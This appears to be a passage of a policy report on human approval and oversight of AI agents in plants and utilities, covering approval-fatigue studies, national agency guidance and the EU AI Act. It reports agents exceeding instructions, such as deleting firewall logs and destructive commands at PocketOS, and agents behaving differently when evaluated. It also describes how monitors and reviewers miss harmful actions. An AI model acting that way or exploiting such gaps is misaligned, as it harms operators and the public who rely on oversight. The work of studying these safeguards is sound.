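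Planting a harmful request is a better test. Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to work with the agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers blocked only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

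Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with its own check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment and would probably have been more careful with their own company's database. But the lower stakes do not explain why they caught less as the session went on.

The automated check also makes mistakes. An early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That will help only if they review these changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed ordinary requests.

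### 200 requests a day

In an invented example, an AI agent at a waterworks sends a reviewer 200 requests a day, of which one in 500 is harmful. The reviewer spends a minute on each request and catches 60% of the harmful ones.

Harmful requests: 200 ÷ 500 × 365 = 146 a year

Harmful requests approved: 146 × 0.4 = about 58 a year

Time spent reviewing: 200 × 1 minute = 3 hours 20 minutes a day

The reviewer spends over three hours a day reviewing requests and still approves more than one harmful action a week. A harmful request arrives only once every two and a half days, among about 500 others, and Bainbridge thought people were incapable of this kind of monitoring. If the reviewer caught only 13.6% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, about 126 harmful actions a year would go ahead.

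### Sending fewer requests

Many users already turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners indicated that how closely they monitor an agent depends on the perceived risk, their trust in the agent, and practical factors such as time and fatigue.

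People do not necessarily judge approval requests better when they receive fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Another group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing whether the assistant should always act, ask first or never act. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

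The rules themselves let few of these actions through. Most rules told the assistant to ask, and people approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan's results do not establish why, though having written rules may have made people feel protected. In a third group, an AI model selected which requests people saw. They saw only 10 and blocked 53.9%, much closer to the first group. The model had shown them all seven unrequested actions. In practice, such actions would be rarer and a model would miss some.

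In the waterworks example, suppose software handles 180 of the 200 daily requests and sends the reviewer the other 20, but lets through 17% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's early check did. About 25 harmful requests a year then get past the software, and 121 reach the reviewer. If the reviewer still catches 60%, 48 of those 121 go ahead, and the yearly total of harmful requests that go ahead rises from 58 to 73. If the reviewer works the same hours but spends 10 minutes on each request, and so catches 90%, the total falls to 37. Filtering therefore reduces harm in this example only if the reviewer uses the time saved to catch more of the harmful requests.

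### Showing consequences instead of commands

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes 31 reports in which the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A short command that starts a script looks routine, even though the script could do almost anything.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what a request should show. In one of their examples, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent asks to send a file to the auditor, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four designs, made 960 decisions, half of them on forbidden actions:

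| What the request shows | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The final improvement, from showing the log to stating the consequence, may be due to chance, because the estimated effect ranges from 20 points fewer forbidden approvals to 4 points more. Stating the consequence did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People would probably pay less attention in real use, where far fewer than half of the requests are harmful.

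For the solvent tank, this approach would replace "set pump to 200" with "the tank will overflow in 40 minutes". Somebody has to build the model that makes this prediction, and the reviewer may believe the prediction even if it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend linking each statement to evidence the reviewer can check, and testing whether people notice when a summary is wrong.

### Practice and time to think

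Bainbridge suggests that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce unknown faults, so operators should learn general strategies too. Some operators may want the practice. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

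The case for manual practice follows from the premises about skill, but Bainbridge did not test it. Running a plant by hand during normal operation may maintain an operator's basic skills without preparing them for a serious fault, so operators of a plant like the ENEOS column probably need to practice both routine manual control and responding to serious faults.

People also need time to use what they know. Bainbridge writes that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often the experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Engineers can give operators more time by setting alarms earlier and by automating the first few actions to keep the process stable while they look for the cause.

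### Second reviewers and responsibility for safety

Requiring a second approver, as some companies do for changes to live software, may not catch more errors. In a later experiment with the same flight task, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs missed as many events and followed as much wrong advice as those working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each piece of advice did not help. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve and watched the same screen, so a second approver who examines a request separately might do better.

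Students who were taught about the two kinds of automation bias error followed wrong advice less often, 2.59 times out of 6 compared with 3.84 after normal training, but they missed just as many events. This matters for the EU AI Act, which relies partly on making human overseers aware of automation bias.

The evidence for making reviewers answer for safety rather than output is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully. A better reason not to judge reviewers on output is that a reviewer whose pay depends on it loses money by refusing a request. The investigators of the 2003 blackout had a similar concern when they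 recommended protecting operators from retaliation for disconnecting customers.

A company that makes someone responsible for catching harmful requests also needs to know how many that person catches. It could plant harmless test requests that look dangerous, as Anthropic did, and count how many the reviewer refuses. Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing the number of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. The tests should therefore be rare, and reviewers should know they happen.

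## Joint guidance from national cybersecurity agencies

National cybersecurity agencies also rely on human approval in their advice on AI. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published jointly by nine agencies from seven countries, covers AI in plants and utilities. The ASD ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), published by six agencies from five of those countries, covers AI agents, mainly in ordinary IT systems.

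### Language models and safety decisions

In their December 2025 principles, CISA and its partners write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false information.

What this advice covers depends on what counts as a safety decision. The agencies use "safety" to mean functional safety, so a language model clearly should not decide whether to trip the inlet of the solvent tank. Changing the pump's set point is a normal control decision but can still overfill the tank, so it is less clear whether the model may do it. A cautious owner would treat a change to any set point that could by itself cause a trip as a safety decision. A model that only explains alarms makes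 no decision, but the agencies warn that false information can lead operators into unsafe conditions.

For AI in general, the agencies advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and latency (delay). Latency is a better reason to keep slow AI out of fast control loops altogether than to add a person, who is usually slower than the software. The agencies advise limiting control without a human in the loop, not prohibiting it. The learned controllers at Google's data centres and on the ENEOS column act without approval but within narrow ranges, which seems compatible with this advice.

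### How the December advice works in a plant

Suppose an AI model in a company's office predicts when the tank's pump will need repair. The agencies prefer that a computer inside the plant push selected readings or summaries out to a buffer, where the model can read the copies without access to the plant. If the model instead had a permanent login to the plant's database, an intruder who took over the model could use that login to get into the plant.

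Pushing data out of the plant to a model works well when the model only informs people. A model that runs a pump also needs a path for its commands, so this arrangement cannot protect the plant from it in the same way. It also helps little when the AI is built into a controller. For such products, the agencies advise buyers to ask where the AI is, whether it can work without a constant internet connection, and how operators can switch it off. They also say suppliers should tell customers if they find that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

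Owners should also set thresholds at which a process returns to conventional or manual control. The agencies give no values, so the figures in this example are invented. An AI controller is supposed to hold the tank at 6 metres, and the owner allows half a metre either way. If the AI wrongly sets the pump to 200, the level passes 6.5 metres after 5 minutes, and conventional control takes over 35 minutes before the tank would overflow. The threshold should use a different sensor from the AI, because it would be useless if its level sensor stuck along with the AI's.

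Stricter precautions apply when an AI changes control logic, the program that a controller follows. A wrong set point is one bad number, but a wrong rule affects every later reading. The agencies suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to create points at which a person intervenes. An AI that adjusts the tank's level control might have to wait for approval in three situations:

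- its new rule would allow a pump rate above 40
- a second gauge disagrees with the first
- the plant is moving from normal operation to start-up.

Between these points, the AI could change the logic without approval. That may be acceptable for normal control, but IEC 61511 requires authorisation before anyone modifies a safety system. If the AI only recommends changes, the agencies suggest reviewing them through the site's existing change process.

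The AI should also have an identity in the logs separate from those of people and ordinary machines. If a log records only that "operator2" set the pump to 200, investigators cannot tell whether a person or a program did it. A separate identity also makes it easier to withdraw the AI's access without locking out the operators. This identity does not explain why the AI chose 200, and the agencies call it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology.

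The agencies advise owners to compare how often an AI raises false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a pump develops a fault on one day in 1,000, and a model detects 95% of faults but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other days. Over 1,000 days it produces about 11 alarms, of which about 10 are false. An operator could easily learn to ignore the alarms, and would then miss the real fault.

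The agencies write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," but they do not say which humans. They advise owners to agree on roles with the AI developer, the equipment supplier and the system integrator. The guidance prevents a company from blaming its software, but it is much less specific than the nuclear rules, which specify the lowest rank that may approve an emergency departure from the licence. If the contracts are vague, the operator on shift may get the blame for the model's errors, even though a supplier trained it and a manager bought it.

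### How approval works for AI agents

In one hypothetical scenario in the May 2026 guidance, a company uses an agent to install security patches and gives it broad write access to files. A malicious insider asks the agent to patch every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group.

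Under the practices that ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend, the same request would go roughly like this:

1. Before the agent starts work, the system's designers or operators classify its possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They decide which actions need approval, and the agent has no part in that decision.
2. When the insider's request arrives, a central service checks whether this user and this agent may do each part of it. A permission from the day the agent started is not enough.
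3. The patching goes ahead. The request to delete logs goes into quarantine until a person has reviewed it.
4. If the person approves, the agent receives a credential for that task, which expires afterwards.
5. A monitoring system records what happened, in a log that the agent cannot change.

Other actions that should wait for a person's approval include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. People should also be able to interrupt an agent while it works and reverse its actions afterwards.

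The agencies propose that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and that high-stakes actions also need a person's approval. If two agents each miss 10% of bad requests independently, both miss only 1%. But if they run on the same model and read the same false data, they may miss the same 10%, much as one failed sensor can disable both an alarm and a trip that rely on it. The agencies warn that agents can accept each other's false outputs. Approval by several agents should therefore count as a separate layer only if tests show that the agents make different mistakes.

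The agencies advise companies to deploy agents in phases, starting with little access. Companies can extend an agent's autonomy when continuous evaluation supports it and reduce it after failures. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so a clean test record is weaker evidence for extending autonomy than it seems.

An agent that is uncertain should by default stop and refer the matter to a person. This is sensible for approving an invoice, but in a plant, an agent that stops after turning on a pump may leave a tank filling. Stopping there has to include a handover to conventional control or to an operator who is ready to take over.

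It can be hard to establish afterwards who or what caused an error. In another scenario, one agent plans a payment, another retrieves the data and a third carries it out, and the logs are too scattered to show which agent went wrong. The agencies want companies to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. They also recommend testing whether agents can get around human approval. Companies should also test the people who give approval, since most people in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through.

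### Who decides what counts as high-impact

Neither document is binding, and the May guidance sets no numerical threshold for a high-impact action. In practice, the organisation that builds or runs the agent decides which actions count as high-impact. It also pays for the reviewers and loses time whenever the agent waits for approval, so it has a reason to classify actions as low-impact.

There is still a good case for flexible guidance, because the same command can be harmless in one plant and dangerous in another. A company could, for example, require approval for any action that people could not correct within the process safety time. The operator of the solvent tank can correct a pump rate of 200 in time if the alarm is set at 7 metres but not at 9, so the command would need approval only with the higher alarm. An agency could not determine this without knowing the alarm's height.

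Flexible advice is quicker to revise than law, and agencies from several countries can agree on it without reconciling their legal systems. But nobody has to check how a company applies it. In process safety, a company sets its own target for tolerable risk but has to show by calculation that its design meets the target. Companies that use agents could likewise choose their own threshold, write down their reasons and have an outside auditor check them. This would be more useful than a single national threshold and harder to evade than a general instruction to be careful.

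### Low-risk tasks in critical infrastructure

The May guidance is less consistent about where agents should be used. The agencies note that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". On the same page, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. CISA (2026) made a similar remark about agents in mission-critical environments when it announced the guidance.

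The two statements can both be true if the agents do minor work in important places, such as sorting emails at a waterworks. Approval rules for high-impact actions also make sense when all the tasks are supposed to be low-risk, because a minor task can lead to a major action, as it did at PocketOS. The agencies recommend preventing agents approved for low-risk tasks from moving into higher-risk activities on their own.

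The guidance does not address whether an organisation that already uses agents for riskier work should stop. Its introduction would limit agents to low-risk tasks "only", but its conclusion is softer and advises companies to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with" such tasks, which lets them add riskier ones later. The softer version is probably closer to what companies will do, and it fits better with the advice on phased deployment. It also makes the approval rules more important, because agents would eventually take on actions that require approval.

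### Zero trust in operational technology

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which five US agencies published on 29 April, helps show which parts of the May advice suit a plant. Zero trust means that a system does not trust users or devices just because they are inside the network. It checks access repeatedly in case an intruder has already got in. The guide does not mention AI, but its rules for changes and access would also affect AI tools.

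The guide recommends that changes to control systems follow the management-of-change procedure that chemical plants use, with a complete backup immediately before and after each change. An AI that rewrote a controller's logic every hour could hardly follow this procedure, so a site that adopts the guide would have to restrict the AI to proposing changes or adjusting settings within ranges people have already approved.

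The May guidance recommends fresh cryptographic proof of an agent's identity before every privileged request. A failed check that would delay a task in an office could block a command to close a valve in a plant. The April guide calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and recommends providing it through "break-glass" accounts that are time-limited and strictly audited. Given the PocketOS incident, letting an agent read the credentials for these accounts would be unwise.

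The guide also acknowledges that operators in some plants share privileged accounts. Giving the AI its own identity would still separate its actions from theirs, but the log would not show which operator approved a request. To hold a named person responsible, a plant would need individual logins for approvals, or at least a signed record kept alongside the shared account.

CISA and its partners advise owners to decide in advance when to disconnect systems during an intrusion and who has the authority to do so. If an intruder reaches the safety network, shutting the plant down can limit the harm to financial losses. If the intruder has reached only a disconnected engineering workstation, the owner may keep the plant running. The agencies consider it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply ordinary IT rules to all operational technology, which also supports flexible guidance.

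### When the agent itself causes the incident

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling agents that act outside their instructions. It uses "super intelligence" (SI), the US administration's current term for AI in general. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. One example is an agent that manipulates physical actuators without authorisation.

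The agencies would probably treat the agent as the primary cause of the deletion at PocketOS, because it broke a rule against destructive commands. They would not treat an agent as the primary cause if it opened a valve because an attacker had planted instructions in its input. The distinction helps investigators decide whether to look for an attacker or a fault in the agent's controls. The first response at the plant should be the same in either case, because somebody has to close the valve.

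The October practices also expect worse behaviour from agents than the earlier documents do. The May advice was to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly". The October practices say developers should design security controls expecting agents to frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities and wrong settings. By that standard, a powerful token in a file that an agent can read is a foreseeable cause of an incident. Organisations should also be able to block, contain or terminate an agent rapidly, and should check and strengthen its containment before letting it resume. This resembles the rule that people investigate a trip before restarting a plant.

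However, the practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and the agencies say only that the practices "may" apply to companies that deploy such agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the document as the US government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test models. Terminating the agent may end an incident in a sandbox, but in a plant the company also needs to return to conventional control, as the December principles recommend.

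There is still no common scale for incident severity. The agencies tell organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. The last three practices cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. That concern seems justified for a waterworks that receives strange commands from another company's agent, because its staff may not know where the commands come from and the practices do not oblige the developer to tell them.

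Responsibility for harm caused by an agent also remains unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a 2 November bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters still to be clarified. For now, a plant owner who lets a supplier's agent operate equipment has to settle responsibilities in the contract, including who may stop the agent, who takes over the equipment and who must report the incident.

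## The EU AI Act: human oversight of safety components

Unlike the agencies' guidance, which is voluntary, the European Union's AI Act is law. It gives oversight duties to both the provider of a high-risk AI system, which develops it and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but in July 2026 the EU amended it and postponed the high-risk duties, so providers and deployers don't have to meet them yet.

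### Which infrastructure software is high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under either Article 6(1) or Article 6(2) of the Act. Article 6(1) applies if the system is a safety component of a product covered by certain other EU laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require a third-party assessment of the product. Article 6(2) applies if the system's intended use is listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, these components are included because their failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt social and economic activity.

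Point 2 does not cover chemical plants. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), it does not cover oil storage or nuclear energy production either. Failures at any of these sites can kill people. AI at a chemical plant or oil depot can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), for example as a safety component of pressure equipment. The Commission also counts only physical harm to people or property, so an agent that deletes a car rental company's bookings would not qualify.

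Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, includes the amended definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction creates such dangers. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, efficiency and automation, but Article 6(1b) brings such a system back in if its failure would endanger health and safety.

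This test depends on the software's purpose and the consequences of its failure, and much less on whether it acts or only informs. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a tool that translates conversations between a transport control centre and its drivers. But the distinction does matter in some of the Commission's examples, where a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk and one that only analyses traffic flow is not.

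The draft guidelines add that the system is high-risk under point 2 only if an EU country has identified its user as a critical entity under a separate directive on resilience. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out that the same system therefore falls outside the rules when another organisation uses it. For example, a pressure monitor could be high-risk at a city's waterworks but not at a village's. The supplier may not know which customers are critical entities, but a waterworks can require compliance in its purchase contract without revealing its status. A court might read the Act more broadly, because the word "critical" in point 2 comes before "digital infrastructure" but not before the supply of water.

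The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) say that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission issued the draft in May 2026, before the EU adopted the new definition, and plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, Secure Privacy reports.

### Four examples

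The table assumes that the user is a critical entity.

| System | High-risk? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Water-pressure monitor | Yes | Little, since the Commission names it as an example |
| AI that sets pump speeds | Uncertain | Its purpose, and whether other equipment would prevent the harm |
| Grid assistant that only advises | Uncertain | How far operators rely on it for critical functions |
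| Tool used solely for cybersecurity | No | Whether it can also affect the physical process |

The water-pressure monitor is the clearest case, even though it does not operate any equipment. If it fails to detect a dangerous rise in pressure, the operator may have no other warning.

The pump controller is harder to classify. Suppose an AI sets pump speeds in a water network to save electricity. An old main can withstand 8 bar, and a wrong speed could raise the pressure to 11 bar and burst the pipe under a busy road. Saving electricity is performance optimisation, which favours excluding the system, but the risk that a malfunction could injure people weighs against exclusion under Article 6(1b). The provider's sales material also matters because it helps define the intended purpose. If the provider advertises that the AI keeps the pressure within safe limits, the system looks much more like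 a safety component.

The Commission would also consider whether a back-up system could prevent the harm. The pump controller is probably high-risk on its own, but probably not if there is an independent relief valve that opens at 7.5 bar. The Commission uses similar reasoning to exclude a program that predicts when gas pipelines need maintenance, because the existing safety systems work independently of it. This is sensible, and engineers look for similar independence between layers of protection at a chemical plant. However, the draft sets no standard for how reliable the back-up must be, such as a safety integrity level, so even the broken high-level switch at Buncefield would have looked adequate on paper.

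The draft guidelines also treat a system as a safety component "only if" it performs one of six protective functions, such as detecting danger or limiting harm. An energy-saving pump controller may perform none of these functions and still be able to burst a water main. If the final guidelines keep this wording, they will be hard to reconcile with Article 6(1b), and the Act would prevail.

The European Commission's examples conflict for the grid assistant. They classify AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown procedures, but not if it detects anomalies for an operator to check. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page repeats both examples. The difference may be the importance of the decision, but an operator checking an anomaly in a power grid would almost always have to consider the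 grid's stability.

A program that warns the control centre of likely outages is also outside the high-risk category, partly because a false warning does not cause an outage. This reasoning does not account for missed warnings, such as those in Ohio in 2003, when alarm software failed. An assistant that is one of several sources of information is probably not high-risk, but one that replaces the alarm system probably should be.

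The Commission holds that human involvement does not change a system's classification, because it does not change the system's purpose. A provider therefore cannot change the classification by adding a confirmation button. This position is hard to reconcile with the example of a system that falls outside the rules because an operator checks the anomalies.

Article 6(3) offers another way out for systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk of harm. It covers AI that does one of the following:

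- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment.

An assistant that finds the written procedure for an overloaded line might qualify as preparatory, but one that recommends opening line 14 would not, because the Commission does not treat a specific recommendation as preparation. If several AI agents jointly influence a decision, an exemption for one does not cover the whole system. McCann FitzGerald expects these exemptions to matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a network does more than a supporting task. A provider that relies on an exemption must still document its reasons and register the system.

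A tool that watches network traffic and alerts security staff is not high-risk, because recital 55 separates cybersecurity components from safety components. The defence agent from KTH is a less obvious case, because its only purpose is security but a restart it orders could overfill a tank. It appears to be exempt under recital 55 but not under the malfunction test in Article 6(1b). A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the exemption for a tool that can restart or disconnect control equipment.

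### Article 14, duty by duty

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The people responsible for oversight must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

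The people overseeing the system must first be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. If the pump controller was trained on data that included no severe winter, its operators should know this before the first hard frost. They also need a way to notice when it behaves oddly, which is difficult if the only pressure gauge they can see is the one the AI uses.

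The provider's second duty is to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is a modest requirement, since teaching students about automation bias only partly helped in Skitka's experiment. A provider could meet it with a good training course, and operators could still accept nearly all of the system's output.

Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. If the AI outputs a pump speed of 80%, for example, the operator needs to know what pressure the AI predicts that speed will produce and how certain the prediction is.

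Under the fourth duty, a person must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For the pump controller, this has to include a way to stop it from reapplying its own setting a minute after an override. Reversal also has physical limits, because restoring the old pump speed does not recover water lost from a burst main.

Finally, a person must be able to intervene or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, and switching everything off is often unsafe for infrastructure. If the stop button also stopped a water utility's pumps, homes and fire hydrants could lose water. The button should probably switch the pumps to conventional control, which has to be in working order when that happens.

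None of these duties requires a person to approve an action before it happens. A controller that changes pump speeds 288 times a day, as often as Google's cooling system makes decisions, could comply if its operators can understand, override and stop it. This is oversight with a human on the loop, whereas California's SB 833 proposed requiring human approval before an action. The EU's approach suits a pump controller whose mistakes take half an hour to cause harm, but it gives little protection when harm occurs within four seconds.

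Article 14 requires people to confirm a system's output only when the system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. At a power station, for example, two people must confirm a facial recognition match of an intruder before anyone acts on it, but the Act does not require anyone to approve an AI's decision to open a circuit breaker.

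### Article 26: who does the overseeing

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. A waterworks that deploys a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs that are under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

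The supervisors at Buncefield were responsible for a tank but had little power to stop the flow into it. Under Articles 14 and 26 together, an overseer of high-risk AI would need both the authority to stop it and a working stop function. So it seems that an operator on the night shift should not have to phone a manager before stopping the system.

Article 26 is vaguer than the rules for nuclear operators because it does not specify a rank, examination, minimum crew or hours of practice. A company can decide that a half-day course makes someone competent, and a regulator might not disagree until after an accident. The Act's general duty on AI training is weaker. Since July 2026, it has required companies to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

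### The delay, and systems already in use

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment of July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties as follows:

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

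The EU's stated reason is that technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. This argument is reasonable for Article 14 in particular, because without a standard, the provider of a pump controller has to guess what counts as effective oversight and may have to redesign the product when the standard appears.

The high-risk duties generally do not apply to systems that reach the market before the deadline, so the delay does more than postpone protection by sixteen months. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warning that such systems may remain outside it indefinitely unless someone substantially alters them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, calls this "a loophole" and says it encourages companies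 to release their riskier systems early.

They were speaking in April 2026. The final amendment clearly exempts later units of the same type and model as well as the units already in use. Suppose a supplier sells its first AI pressure monitor in November 2027. A waterworks that buys the same model in 2035 would still get an exempt system, provided that the design has not changed. This is unusual, since EU product law normally applies to each unit when it goes on sale, even if the model is old.

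Caroli's example was hiring software, but the criticism seems stronger for infrastructure, where equipment often stays in use for decades. The exemption might also discourage improvements, because a significant design change ends it. It is unclear whether retraining a model every year counts as such a change. If it does, few learned controllers will stay exempt for long. Otherwise, a system could stay exempt even after retraining has made it behave quite differently from the one first sold.

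Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many European waterworks belong to cities, but a city-owned company is not necessarily a public authority. A private waterworks can protect itself by demanding compliance in its contracts, though the law would not require it to do so.

### The draft standard on human oversight

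A harmonised standard turns legal requirements into technical ones. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The standard for Article 14 is still a draft.

The European standards bodies originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, according to *prSRPS EN 18229*, a listing from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). They later moved human oversight to a separate Part 3, which ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records as a new project from 11 March 2026. Germany's standards body, DIN, reports that it published the draft on 7 August and that the public could comment until 7 October. That left the standards bodies less than 14 months to deal with the comments and agree on a final text before the infrastructure duties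 begin.

The draft's contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), include three categories of oversight: reviewing results afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. Approval before each action is not a separate category, which is consistent with the Act. The draft also has sections on the time available to react and on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. These could supply the timing condition that Article 14 lacks. For a fault that causes harm within seconds, a provider should have to show what safeguard, other than the operator, protects people.

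Another section covers testing for automation bias, which goes further than the awareness the Act requires. Separate requirements cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and moving to a safe state. The distinction matters in a plant because an operator may be able to disregard a recommendation easily but need several minutes to reverse a command.

### Machinery and network security

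The July amendment largely moves AI in machinery out of the AI Act and into the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, so makers of robots or automated presses will still have to design for human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) lets makers use standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own AI standards.

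The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26. A factory that uses such a machine would therefore have no duty under the AI Act to appoint competent overseers with authority, unless the AI is also high-risk under Annex III. Other EU law requires employers to train workers to use equipment safely, but this training does not by itself give workers the authority to stop a machine.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that meets those requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the maker's declaration of conformity covers them. This avoids duplicate paperwork but does not affect the human oversight requirements in Article 14, which are still needed because a secure controller can run a pump at the wrong speed.

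The NIS2 Directive applies to companies that run infrastructure, including most medium-sized and large ones in energy, drinking water and digital services, whether or not they use AI. Through national laws, it requires them to manage risks to their networks, for instance by controlling access, and to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A waterworks may therefore have to manage a cybersecurity tool under NIS2 even if the tool is not high-risk under the AI Act.

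One event can fall under both NIS2 and the AI Act. If an intruder uses the pump controller to burst a main and someone is badly hurt, the waterworks has to warn the authorities under NIS2 and inform the AI's provider, which must itself report serious incidents under the AI Act. If nobody is hurt and the damage to property is minor, a disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident under the AI Act only when it is "serious and irreversible", so a blackout that ends the next morning might not qualify.

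## California's SB 833: a proposal to require approval before action

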